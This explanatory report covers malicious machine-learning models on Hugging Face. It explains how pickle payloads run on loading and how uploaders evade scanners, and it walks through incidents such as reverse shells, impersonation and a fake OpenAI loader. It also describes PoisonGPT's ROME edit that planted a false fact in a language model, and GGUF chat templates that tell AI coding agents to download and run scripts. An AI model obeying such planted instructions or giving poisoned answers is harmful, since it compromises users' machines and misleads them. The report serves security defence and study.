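# Tracing copies of malicious models after their removal from Hugging Face

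## How models are shared, downloaded and loaded

Hugging Face is a company that runs the largest public website for sharing machine-learning models. Anyone can publish or download a model there. A small number of uploads have turned out to be malicious. Some ran hidden code on the machines of people who opened them, and some falsely carried another publisher's name. Hugging Face removes such models when it learns of them.

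When Hugging Face removes a malicious model, nobody else can download it from the site, but existing copies still work. A company that downloaded the model the day before still has its copy on an engineer's laptop or a server. The company may not be told about the removal, and even if it is, it may not be able to find the copy.

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, describe a model that appeared on Hugging Face on March 27, 2026, and had 108 downloads over three days before their detection tool caught it. None of the site's own scanners had flagged it. Loading the model gave an attacker remote control of the machine. Hugging Face removed it within two days of hearing from them, but a download counter doesn't identify who downloaded a model.

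### Hubs, repositories and revisions

Hugging Face is a *hub*, a public site where anyone can publish and download models. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* that hubs imitate older registries of ready-made code, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. The researchers' copy of Hugging Face's collection, made in August 2022, contained about 63,000 models. By July 2026, Hugging Face put the number above two million. Kaggle and ModelScope are much smaller hubs. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, counted 752,269 models on Hugging Face in July 2024 and 41,346 on the second-largest hub.

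Each model on the hub has its own folder, called a *repository*, with a name in the form owner/model, such as google/pegasus-xsum. The repository contains the weights (the numbers that training produced), a configuration file and usually a model card, which is a page describing the model. If an owner makes a repository private, outsiders who try its address get a "not found" error, according to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*.

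The folder uses git, the version-control system most programmers use, so every time the owner saves a change, git records a new state of the whole folder. Git labels each saved state, called a *revision*, with a 40-character string, the commit hash. Users can download a file from a particular revision by giving a branch name, a tag or the commit hash. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* warns that they must give the full hash, not the seven-character short form that git users are used to. Users who don't specify a revision get the latest state of the main branch. The name google/pegasus-xsum therefore refers to whatever the owner put there most recently, and two colleagues who download "the same model" a week apart may have different files.

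A *hash* in general is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The same contents always give the same hash, and changing a single byte gives a different one. A company that knows the hash of a bad file can therefore search its disks for that file even after someone has renamed it. (The hub uses several kinds of hash, and mixing them up will spoil the search.)

### From upload to copy

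To publish a model, a person needs an account and an access token with write permission. They then upload the files with git or Hugging Face's Python library. This process does little to verify that the owner is who the name suggests. Hugging Face lets organizations prove that they control a matching web domain, but when Jiang and colleagues checked, only 199 of 6,243 organizations had done so. Only 132 of 63,182 repositories had cryptographic signatures on their files' history.

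Once a model is uploaded, users can copy it to another machine in half a dozen ways. The most common in tutorials is a line of Python that names the repository. A library such as Transformers then fetches the files and loads them in the same step, so the user may not think of it as a download. Hugging Face's own client library can fetch a single file, and it keeps a copy in a folder on the user's disk (the *local cache*) to avoid fetching it again. Hugging Face's *Downloading models* also lists a terminal command, `hf download`, and cloning with git, which copies the repository as a folder. Users can also download files in a browser from the "Files and versions" tab, as Baeldung explains for beginners. The newest method is to mount a repository, which makes it look like a folder on the local disk, while the software fetches only the bytes a program reads.

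Larger companies often put their own server between the hub and their staff. With JFrog's Artifactory, for example, staff request models from an internal *proxy repository*, which fetches the files from the hub and passes them on; JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* describes the setup. The financial technology company Ant Group ran a mirror of Hugging Face on its own infrastructure, where Zhao and colleagues monitored more than 705,000 models. In both arrangements, the hub connects directly to the company's server but not to the engineer who wanted the model.

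Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners, who described a routine of downloading a few candidate models, fine-tuning them (training them further on their own data), comparing their test results and deploying the best one. The rejected models stay on disk unless someone deletes them. A build server, which automatically assembles and tests a company's software, may also download another copy of the model.

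The chosen model often ends up in a container image, a package holding a program and everything it needs to run. The image can include the weights, or it can fetch them from the hub each time the container starts. Hugging Face has been moving the images in its Dell Enterprise Hub, a catalogue of ready-to-run models, from the first design to the second. This makes a large difference to anyone tracing a malicious copy, because when the image includes the weights, every server that receives it holds the model without ever having contacted the hub.

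### Downloading without an account

Anyone can download most public models without an account. Hugging Face's *Hub Rate limits* lists a separate quota for anonymous visitors. As of September 2025, they could make 3,000 file requests every five minutes from each IP address, compared with 5,000 for a user with a free account. A warning in the company's Python library, as found in GeneNetwork's copy of the code, calls logging in "recommended but still optional" for public models.

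Some organizations deliberately stay anonymous. In *Too Many Requests Error When Accessing Hugging Face API Without Authentication*, on the company's forum, Mikhail wrote that a team using hub models in its software tests sends no token "due to security reasons". This is a sensible precaution against leaking the token, but it also prevents the hub from identifying the team.

Whether users are logged in when they download a model determines whether they can later get a warning. An anonymous download gives the hub an IP address and a time, and the address may belong to a university, a cloud provider or an office of several thousand people. A logged-in download is linked to an account. The group of logged-in users is probably larger than the access rules alone would suggest, because once a user has logged in, the client library by default attaches their token to every request, including those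 that don't need one.

An author can restrict downloads by turning on access requests, which makes the model *gated*. People must then share their username and email address before they can download the files. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, this setting is off by default, and access is granted only to individuals, not to whole organizations. The contact details go to the model's author, so they are little help in tracing copies if the author is the attacker. A company can also require its staff to log in whenever they visit the hub from the office network, but Hugging Face offers this setting only after manually checking the company's network addresses.

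### What happens when a file loads

A model in use is a collection of Python objects in memory, mostly large grids of numbers called tensors. Saving the model writes those objects to a file, and loading it rebuilds them. *Pickle* is Python's own format for such files, and PyTorch, the library behind most models on the hub, uses it by default.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, Python carries out each instruction as it reads it, from first to last. Most instructions just put data, such as text or a number, on a stack. Others import a function by name or call that function with whatever is on the stack as its input. Harmless files need both of these, because rebuilding a tensor means calling the function that makes tensors, but ordinary pickle loading does not check which function the file names.

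A pickle can only name functions that already exist on the machine, and cannot contain the definition of a new one. This restriction is weak because Python has a built-in function that runs text as a program. An attacker can name that function and supply the text.

The code therefore runs during loading, before anyone uses the model, and the user may see nothing wrong. In Hugging Face's harmless demonstration, an inserted instruction prints a taunt, and then the original data loads intact. The harmful code, or *payload*, can also be tiny, because a modern PyTorch file is an archive that stores the model's numbers separately from the pickled instructions for assembling them. Some attackers omit the numbers. The weights file in the March 2026 case was 10.2 kilobytes, while a model of that description would need about 300 megabytes.

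Of 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found in their main 2026 scan, 22 acted when a program loaded them and 19 acted only when the program later used them.

Other formats, including joblib and dill, have the same weakness as pickle. Zhao and colleagues sorted 15 formats by whether a file can carry code, and put TensorFlow and Keras formats in a middle group, where code can hide in custom components. They rated the formats of NumPy, Python's library for numerical arrays, as safe. That rating now looks too generous, because four of Ali and Case's 41 models were NumPy files, which can contain pickled objects that run if the user has allowed it.

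Hugging Face developed the *safetensors* format to address these risks. A safetensors file has a header giving the name, shape and type of each tensor, followed by the raw numbers. It contains no instructions to import or call anything, so the loader has nothing to execute. In *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), Hugging Face describes it as the default format for distributing models on the hub and says it is working with PyTorch's developers on using it inside PyTorch itself. The format only protects against code in the weights file. Somebody may still have tampered with the numbers, and a repository can hold Python scripts alongside a clean safetensors file.

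Pickle is still in use, though, and Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) called this a pervasive problem that September. Until version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function would follow any instruction in a pickle file, which PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* called "inherently unsafe". Since 2.6, and still in 2.13, the default has been a restricted mode that permits only the functions and types needed to rebuild tensors and other simple data, plus any that the user has approved. If the file refers to anything else, loading stops with an error.

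The restricted mode would stop a crude payload, but users can switch it off and it has had security flaws. The error message explains how to switch it off, with a warning to do so only for a trusted source, and an engineer in a hurry may well follow those instructions. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* also documents a setting that turns the mode off throughout a program for any load that does not specify a mode. Corgea's *PyTorch* entry for a 2025 flaw describes full code execution despite the restriction. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes another flaw, in which a crafted file corrupts memory and could also lead to code execution. PyTorch's *torch.load* page still warns users never to load data from an untrusted source.

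PyTorch's default also has no effect on files that other libraries open. Hugging Face's download guide includes an example that downloads a joblib file from the Hub and immediately loads it.

### What the hub's scanners do

Hugging Face scans every file each time an owner saves a change. One scan uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. Another reads a pickle's instructions without running them, lists the functions the file would import, and highlights the suspicious ones next to the file's name. ClamAV did not detect pickle attacks at first, but Cisco has since updated it to detect them in common model files.

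Outside companies also help scan files on the hub. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page describes how JFrog's results appear there, and Hugging Face has a similar arrangement with Protect AI. VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, announced in October 2025 that it was connecting its analysis to the hub (VirusTotal, 2025).

When a scan finds a file unsafe, Hugging Face mostly just labels it. JFrog's 2024 report *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* said that the hub marked dangerous pickle files as unsafe but let people download them anyway. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* documentation, as of July 2026, describes much the same practice. One unsafe file is enough to trigger a warning to users, and the company advises the repository's owner to delete the file, which helps only if the owner means well. The documentation mentions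 no automatic block. The warning is also easy to miss, since a build script that fetches the model by name never opens the web page. Hugging Face does disable malicious repositories, but in the March 2026 case, and in one that JFrog described two years earlier, it did so after people had reported them.

The label's reliability depends on the scan. Picklescan, the tool behind the hub's pickle check, works from a list of dangerous functions. A researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *hugging face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* objected that such lists cannot keep up as attackers change their methods. Ali and Case's figures support this objection. Picklescan caught 23 of their 41 malicious models, and the best of the four comparable scanners caught 38. The comparison favors their own tool, because the test used 41 models that tool had already found.

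False alarms are probably a major reason the hub labels files instead of blocking them. Ali and Case ran those four scanners on 10,000 models and got 565 positives in total. Manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious.

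## The malicious uploads and how they caused harm

The malicious uploads that researchers have found on Hugging Face do harm in three ways. Some files run hidden code when a program loads them. Some repositories contain a harmful script and instructions to run it. A model can also do harm without harmful code if the uploader has changed its weights so that it gives false answers.

Each kind of upload leaves different traces. Hidden code in a model file usually starts other programs or connects to the attacker's server, and a company may have logs of that activity long after the file is gone. A harmful script also leaves evidence on the machine, but it can look like any other Windows infection, so investigators may never connect it with a model. Altered weights do nothing unusual to the machine that runs them, so the only evidence is the file itself and the occasional wrong answer.

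An uploader can also pose as a well-known company, which makes people more likely to download any of these.

### Code that runs on loading

In its 2024 survey, JFrog counted about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful payloads. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news summary of the survey, 95 percent of them were PyTorch models and about 20 percent opened a *reverse shell*, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Because the victim's machine starts the connection, it can get through the many firewalls that block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones.

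JFrog's main example was baller423/goober2, which a new user had uploaded. Its payload first checked the operating system. On Linux or a Mac, it connected to a fixed address and started a command shell with its input and output attached to that connection. This happened in the background, so the program loading the model could keep running. On Windows, the payload kept trying until it got a connection and then passed the attacker's commands to PowerShell, the Windows command-line tool.

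The address belonged to KREONET, a South Korean research network, which JFrog took as a possible sign that researchers were involved. Soon after goober2 disappeared, JFrog found the same payload in other repositories with different addresses. One of them, star23/baller13, had a warning in its model card not to download it. Zhao and colleagues later counted ten malicious models from the star23 account, with shells that connected to Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. They suspected that the uploader was hiding behind proxy servers, although the uploader could also have rented servers in those countries.

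To find out what the uploader wanted, JFrog set up a decoy machine with fake passwords and let it connect. No commands arrived, and the connection dropped after a day. This is only weak evidence that the uploader was harmless, since a real attacker might have recognized the decoy or not been watching that day.

ReversingLabs, another security company, found two more models with reverse shells in early 2025. The hub's scanner had not marked either as unsafe. Both files used an unusual type of compression, so PyTorch's normal loading function couldn't open them. The pickle inside each was also broken. To show that a broken pickle is still dangerous, ReversingLabs made one with a harmless instruction to write a text file. Python created the text file before it reached the damaged part and reported an error. Picklescan also reported an error, but didn't warn about the dangerous function.

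ReversingLabs thought the two models looked more like a test of a new method than an attack on anyone in particular. That seems right, because a victim would have had to unpack the file specially before loading it. One of the repositories was called glockr1/ballr7, which resembles the earlier "baller" names, but anyone who had read JFrog's report could have copied those names.

An uploader can get past a scanner by choosing a function that is not on the scanner's list, packing the file in a layout the scanner doesn't support, or damaging the file so that the scanner stops scanning. Ali and Case tried 29 published evasion tricks on four scanners, and none of the scanners caught all of them.

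Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes files that look much more like the work of a real attacker. One account had uploaded several PyTorch files, two of them only 495 bytes long. Loading either one fetched a script from the attacker's server and ran it without saving it to disk. A third file, wsc.pth, checked the machine's processor type and then downloaded a 2.8-megabyte program from the same Hugging Face repository. The program was built with VShell, a tool for controlling other people's computers remotely. It connected to the attacker through Cloudflare Tunnel, a service that hides a server's real address.

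Keeping the program on Hugging Face helped disguise the download, because a company that logs its network traffic would see the infected machine fetch one more file from a site it already used. Only the later connection through Cloudflare would look new. Hugging Face's page did show a warning on these files, though.

Ali and Case also found a repository called cgruzicka/test-lora-weights, which imitated a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that adapts a larger model. When loaded, it ran commands that identified the user and the machine, then read the system's list of user accounts and collected the environment variables. It sent the results out over ordinary encrypted web connections. Environment variables are settings that programs read when they start, and engineers often keep passwords for cloud services in them.

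Datasets, like model weights, could carry code that ran on loading. A dataset on the hub could include its own loading script, which Hugging Face's library ran by default at the time of Zhao and colleagues' study. They found nine malicious loading scripts, which a search limited to models would miss. The script in Besthpz/best closed the Chrome browser, decrypted its saved passwords and cookies and sent them to a remote server. Another, in Yash2998db/stan_small, sent out the user's name, details of the system and a list of running programs.

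### False names

An uploader can easily use a misleading name. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (5stars217, 2024) explained that a user with any email address could create a Hugging Face organization under any name that nobody had taken. 5stars217, a security researcher, called this the most effective way they had found to get malicious models in front of people. Engineers may also join a fake organization that they believe is their employer's and upload the company's models there, which lets the attacker read and change them.

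Hugging Face's badge for verified organizations gives only limited protection. Jiang and colleagues argued that so few organizations had one that users could infer very little from its absence. The security company Protect AI added in *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* that an engineer who downloads a model with a line of code never sees the badge.

Protect AI scanned more than 500,000 models and found organizations posing as Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and 23andMe. It described two cases in detail. In one, the uploader of alshaya/mobilenet posed as Alshaya Group, a multinational retailer, and the model file sent the user's environment variables to the attacker. Hugging Face's scan had not flagged the file. The other repository, facebook-llama/custom_code, imitated Meta's official account. Three harmful Python files stored with the weights contacted an outside web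 address when somebody used the model. They ran only if the user had set `trust_remote_code`, an option that allows a repository's own Python files to run, but people are more likely to set it for a model they think is Meta's.

The best-known impersonation is the fake 23andMe model, which the genetic testing company had nothing to do with. Ian Swanson, Protect AI's chief executive, described the case to Forbes in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands Of Malicious Files To Hugging Face Repository* summarizes the Forbes report. Swanson said that code hidden in the model silently searched the victim's machine for passwords to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. A thief could use those passwords to run up large computing bills for the victim. Hugging Face deleted the model after learning of the risk.

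There is less evidence for this case than for the others. Protect AI's own article lists 23andMe among the impersonated companies but gives no repository name, file name or payload for it. A company checking whether it had a copy would therefore have little to search for.

Swanson also told Forbes that Protect AI had found over 3,000 malicious files that year, while JFrog had counted about 100 malicious models. One model can contain several files, and Protect AI had more time. It may also have used a looser definition of "malicious". Both companies sell products that scan models, so they have some reason to prefer larger numbers.

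### A script for the user to run

On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the uploader had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an added instruction for users to copy the repository to their machine and run `start.bat` on Windows, or `loader.py` on Linux or a Mac.

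The repository also looked popular. It reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models in under 18 hours and had 667 likes. HiddenLayer found that 657 of the accounts behind those likes had names following one of two patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. A program had probably generated them.

When a user ran `loader.py`, it first printed fake training output to look like a real loader. It then called a function whose name suggested that it verified the files. This function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden PowerShell window. The script hid any errors. The command worked only on Windows, so on Linux or macOS this step failed without the user noticing.

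On Windows, the attack continued in stages:

1. The hidden command downloaded a second script, which asked the user for administrator rights.
2. That script downloaded the main program and told Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows, to ignore it.
3. To start the program with the highest privileges, the script created a scheduled task with a name like that of Microsoft Edge's updater. It deleted the task a few seconds later.
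4. The program collected saved passwords and cookies from browsers, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, keys for logging in to other machines, and screenshots. It sent them to the attacker's server.

The program didn't install itself permanently. It needed to run only once, because stolen cookies can let an attacker into an account without the password or the second login step. HiddenLayer therefore told anyone who had run the files on Windows to treat the machine as fully compromised, wipe it and replace every password stored on it.

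Neither safetensors nor PyTorch's restricted loading mode would have stopped this attack, because the harmful code was in a separate script that the user started. Fetching the command from an outside site let the attacker change the payload at any time without changing the repository, so two people with identical copies might have received different malware.

HiddenLayer then found six more repositories with a nearly identical loader, all uploaded on April 24 by an account called anthfu. Their names suggested that they were versions of popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. All seven repositories fetched their command from the same address, but a warning about privacy-filter alone would not have covered the other six.

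### PoisonGPT

In July 2023, Daniel Huynh and Jade Hardouin of the French company Mithril Security published *PoisonGPT*, a demonstration of altered weights. They edited one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, to change its answer for "first man who landed on the moon" to "Yuri Gagarin". (Gagarin was the first person in space and never went to the moon.) They intended the rest of the model to work as before.

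Huynh and Hardouin then uploaded the edited model under the name EleuterAI, which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI. They admitted that this disguise depended on users making a mistake, since only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its real account. Hugging Face disabled the repository after they publicly called the model malicious. They continued to offer the model for testing under their own company's name.

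They edited the fact with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Meng, Bau and colleagues had developed this method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to test a theory about where language models store facts. They gave GPT-2 XL sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They scrambled the model's internal representation of "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely, and then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones made it likely again.

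Across 1,000 facts, the scrambling reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect seemed to come from the *MLP*, the part of each layer that processes each position in the text separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject once the model has read the subject's name.

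ROME treats one matrix in such an MLP, W, as a lookup table. A list of numbers representing the subject goes in (the key, *k*), and a list representing what the model associates with the subject comes out (the value, *v*). An edit then takes three steps:

1. Find the key. ROME puts the subject after about 50 short random texts, runs each through the model and averages the numbers that reach the matrix.
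2. Find the new value. ROME searches for a *v* that makes the model most likely to give the new answer. A penalty discourages values that would change the model's idea of what the subject is.
3. Change the matrix so that *k* now produces *v*, while disturbing the other entries as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys that normally reach the matrix. Multiplying W′ by *k* gives exactly *v*, so the edited matrix now stores the new fact. For any other key *q*, the output changes by Λ multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, which is close to zero if *q* has little in common with *k*, so a question about an unrelated fact, such as the capital of France, should still get the right answer. The method is called "rank-one" because every row of the added matrix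 is a multiple of the same row.

According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default. The edit changes one matrix in that layer and leaves the rest of the model and its file format the same. The edited model would load normally even from a safetensors file, and a scanner looking for harmful code would find nothing.

### Whether anyone could have detected the edit

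Huynh and Hardouin said that standard benchmarks would not catch PoisonGPT. They ran the original and edited models on the ToxiGen benchmark and found that the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They argued that if the original passed a safety threshold, the edited model would too.

This test shows very little. *ToxiGen* (2022) is a collection of more than 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, which researchers use to test whether systems recognize hate speech. It doesn't test knowledge of space history. The similar scores suggest that the edit did not damage the model more widely, but Huynh and Hardouin would also have got them if the edit had failed completely.

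A benchmark of factual questions would have been a better test, though it might also have missed the edit. If it had 1,000 questions, including one about the moon landing, one extra wrong answer would lower the score by 0.1 percentage points, which nobody would investigate. Somebody would have to check the moon landing answer specifically, which requires already suspecting it. Huynh and Hardouin were therefore probably right that benchmark scores are a poor way to find a single altered fact, though their own experiment does little to prove it.

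The simplest alternative is to compare the suspicious model with EleutherAI's original, which would show that the weights had changed. This works only if somebody knows which original to use.

Later researchers have also found edits without the original model. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made hundreds of single-fact edits and saved each edited matrix with the answer it was meant to insert. They then trained the rest of the model to output that answer from only the edited matrix and a fixed, meaningless input. On new ROME edits to GPT-J-6B, the method recovered the inserted answer 97.6% of the time, and 94.4% of the time for types of fact absent from the training data.

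Applied to PoisonGPT, such a method might well produce "Yuri Gagarin". It would not directly reveal which question had that answer, although Youssef and colleagues did some work on predicting the type of fact. In these experiments, the researchers also already knew which matrix had changed and what method had changed it, which a company would not know.

The method works because ROME writes the new answer so strongly that it dominates the edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues used the same weakness to undo edits by splitting the matrix into components and removing the strongest ones. With GPT-J, removing 14 components cut the share of prompts that produced the false answer from 100% to about 2%, and 80% went back to the original model's output. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes a similar excess in GPT-2 XL, where a ROME edit produced a signal 35 times as strong as normal at the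 edited layer. A single correction trained on some edits also reversed others outside its training set.

The PoisonGPT edit was hard to find by testing the model's answers, but it was detectable. An attacker who used a gentler method than ROME might leave a weaker signal. Huynh and Hardouin had a commercial reason to stress the danger, because their company was about to launch AICert, a tool for proving where a model came from.

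### How common malicious models are

Two large studies measured how often malicious code appears in uploaded models. Zhao and colleagues built MalHug, a tool that analyzes models without running them, and used it for more than three months on Ant Group's mirror of Hugging Face. MalHug translates the instructions in a pickle file back into readable code, then checks whether data could flow from a sensitive source to a dangerous destination, such as from the user's login name to a network connection. It also searches for known patterns of malicious commands. People then reviewed the results.

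Scanners treat the function `getattr` as unsafe, but none of its 3,775 uses in the models turned out to be malicious. MalHug identified 91 malicious models. Of these, 76 used pickle or a related format, and 15 used the custom components that Keras models can contain.

Ali and Case took the opposite approach with their 2026 tool, ModelShield. It loads each model on an isolated machine, feeds it made-up input and records the resulting requests to the operating system. It is hard to tell which requests come from the model, because loading even an ordinary model can produce thousands of them. ModelShield labels each request with the operation that caused it, and also applies that label to requests from any other programs the model starts. It then compares the sequence of requests with 195 patterns of harmful behavior, such as reading a private key and sending a similar amount of data to an outside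 address.

| | MalHug | ModelShield |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Zhao and colleagues | Ali and Case |
| Models examined | 705,991 on Hugging Face | 105,000 on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope, 10,000 on Kaggle |
| When uploaded | Up to July 2024 | March 25 to May 5, 2026 |
| Method | Reads the code without running it | Runs the model and records its behavior |
| Malicious models | 91 | 41, all on Hugging Face |
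| Share of Hugging Face models | About 1 in 7,800 | About 1 in 2,600 |

The difference in rates doesn't mean that malicious models became three times as common, because MalHug examined almost everything on the hub, including 133,058 repositories with no model in them, while ModelShield covered six weeks of new uploads. The tools also look for different things. Ali and Case kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until August 19, 2026, and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164, or about 1 in 2,100. They found none on ModelScope and Kaggle, but they checked those sites only during the original six weeks and covered far fewer models there.

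ModelShield probably missed some malicious uploads. On a separate test set of 84 malicious files, it initially detected 47, although most of the files it missed did nothing harmful when they ran, and 16 only printed text. It raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files. It also missed three of the eight malicious models that the older scanners had found among 10,000.

Both studies also miss entire kinds of harm. ModelShield runs on Linux, so it cannot detect a payload that works only on Windows. The six anthfu repositories appeared during its six-week scan, but neither of the two models that Ali and Case classed as real malware came from anthfu. The harm from the anthfu repositories also depended on a person following written instructions, and ModelShield only loads and runs model files. Neither tool would have flagged PoisonGPT, because its weights contained no malicious code. The rates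 in the table therefore don't show how many models have altered weights, and nobody seems to have measured that.

### Who uploaded them

Most of the uploaders these studies caught seem to have been testing security tools. At least 31 of Ali and Case's 41 models have "bypass" or "poc" (for "proof of concept") in their names, as in hacnho/pickle-scanner-bypass-smtplib-smtp. Four accounts uploaded 22 of the 41. One model only ran `touch`, which creates an empty file or updates the date on an existing one. JFrog likewise thought that most of the malicious payloads on the hub came from researchers or from people seeking bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws). One payload just opened the Mac's calculator.

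Some of the uploaders were security companies. JFrog said its research team had uploaded a test model from an account called MustEr. Zhao and colleagues used another model from the same account, MustEr/gpt2-elite, to illustrate how MalHug extracts malicious code. Their manual review separated proofs of concept from code that could do direct harm.

A researcher's upload can still hurt someone. The reverse shell in goober2 worked, and whoever controlled the address it connected to could have taken over any machine that loaded the model. JFrog criticized the uploader because researchers are supposed to avoid publishing working attacks. A friendly motive does little to reassure a company that loaded such a file, especially if the company can't confirm it.

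A name can also make real malware look like a test. Ali and Case classed lqc_model and test-lora-weights as real malware, although the first came from an account called LQCTestingSpace and the second has "test" in its name. Either could be a careless experiment or an attacker's attempt to look like one. Ali and Case also classed two models from their later scan as real malware. One of these was disguised as a version of Llama, Meta's language model, and it searched the user's command history for passwords and opened a reverse shell.

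The evidence of a criminal motive is strongest for privacy-filter. The uploader stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and apparently used hundreds of fake accounts to attract victims. HiddenLayer found that a web domain used in the attack had distributed a different malicious program on April 26. That program contacted a server already known from an attack on npm, the JavaScript registry. HiddenLayer called the two campaigns "possibly linked", which is reasonable, although unrelated criminals sometimes rent the same servers.

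Rapid7's case is harder to attribute. A suspected Chinese state-sponsored group has used VShell, but the tool's developer originally made it for authorized security testing, and modified copies still circulate. Rapid7 identified the uploader only as a suspicious account.

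## Downloading, loading and being compromised

Downloading one of these models does not by itself harm anyone. With the models that carry harmful code, an attack usually takes five steps:

1. A machine fetches the file from the hub.
2. That machine, or another one in the organization, keeps a copy.
3. A program loads the file, or a person runs the script that came with it.
4. The payload executes.
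5. The attacker gains access, meaning control of the machine or data from it.

An organization is *exposed* once one of its machines has downloaded the file, and *compromised* only if the attacker gained access. An exposed organization has to find the copy and check whether anyone loaded it. A compromised one also has to replace its passwords and work out what the attacker took. It is hard to prove that a payload ran and achieved nothing, so a cautious organization will treat any machine where it ran as compromised.

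### Where an attack can stop

Some copies last only a few minutes. A build server may fetch a model, load it for a test and then delete everything. The payload can run in that time, so a company that finds no copy on its disks may still have been compromised.

Other copies stay on disk but are never loaded. A proxy repository doesn't need to open the models it stores, and an engineer may download a model and never try it.

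Loading the file doesn't always start the payload either. Of the 84 supposedly malicious files on which Ali and Case tested ModelShield, five needed Python packages that the test machine lacked, and all five behaved maliciously once the packages were installed. Four files called Windows functions on a Linux machine, two more had programming errors, and another two referred to a missing file. Whether a model does harm can therefore depend on the machine that loads it.

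The two models that ReversingLabs found are a harder case, because an engineer who remembers that a model didn't load can't conclude that the payload didn't run. If a user tried to load one in the usual way, the unusual compression would have caused an error and the payload would not have run. If the user first unpacked the file by hand, the broken pickle would also have caused an error, but only after the payload had run. In ReversingLabs' own test file, one extra byte was enough to cause this.

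Whether Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the fake OpenAI model, harmed a user depended partly on their operating system. The harmful step worked only on Windows, so a Mac user who followed the instructions ran the attacker's script but lost nothing. Some Windows users may have escaped harm too. According to HiddenLayer, the password-stealing program checked for signs of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that researchers often use for testing), including a small disk or little memory. Malware with such checks usually stops when it finds such signs, but this isn't reliable protection for anyone who ran the script.

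A model can become dangerous after people have started using it. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones in GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer. Every GGUF file contains a chat template, which the software running the model applies to each prompt.

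Two of the five models came from an account called Mir2k. Both contained a Windows remote-control program, stored after the model's weights, where the software never reads. On November 26, 2026, the uploader changed the template so that the model began every reply with a PowerShell command to unpack and start the program. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) points out that copies from before that date contain the program but not the command. Someone could chat with one of those copies for months without starting the program. Even with a newer copy, a person or another program has to run the command.

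The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted AI coding agents, which can run commands on the user's machine. If the user typed "What is", the model produced an instruction for the agent to download and run a script. In a chat window with no agent attached, the instruction would presumably do nothing.

A payload can also run without giving the attacker access. A firewall may block the connection, or the attacker's server may be offline. Ali and Case reported the server behind the March 2026 reverse shell to AWS, which hosted it, and AWS took action. If AWS shut the server down, the payload would still have run for anyone who loaded the model afterwards, but it would have had no server to connect to.

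Some payloads can harm a victim even if the attacker never reads a file. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes fake versions of the Qwen2 model that mined cryptocurrency, using the victim's computing power and electricity.

The last two steps don't fit altered weights. PoisonGPT had no payload to execute and gave nobody control of a machine. For it to do harm, someone had to ask about the first man on the moon and rely on the wrong answer. Most people would notice that mistake, but a program that copies the model's answers into a database would store it. Loading the model would do no damage, and a company could use it for years without anyone asking the question, but the company would be exposed the whole time.

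### How Hugging Face counts downloads

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the download count on a model's page is the number of GET and HEAD requests for certain files that the hub chooses in each repository. A GET request fetches a file, while a HEAD request returns details such as the file's size but none of its contents.

Hugging Face counts downloads of only certain files, because a model may consist of dozens and counting them all would exaggerate its popularity. By default, it counts config.json, a small file that describes the model's design, and three similar files that some models have instead. Some libraries have their own rules. For example, every GGUF file counts, so a person who copies a whole repository containing eight GGUF versions of a model adds eight downloads.

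This was the rule in October 2024, and it still seems to apply. Users described it the same way in a June 2026 discussion on the company's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, and the Hugging Face employee who later replied did not correct them. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, as of July 2026, download figures "are not deduplicated by user". Only publishers who pay for an extra service can get logs that distinguish between downloaders.

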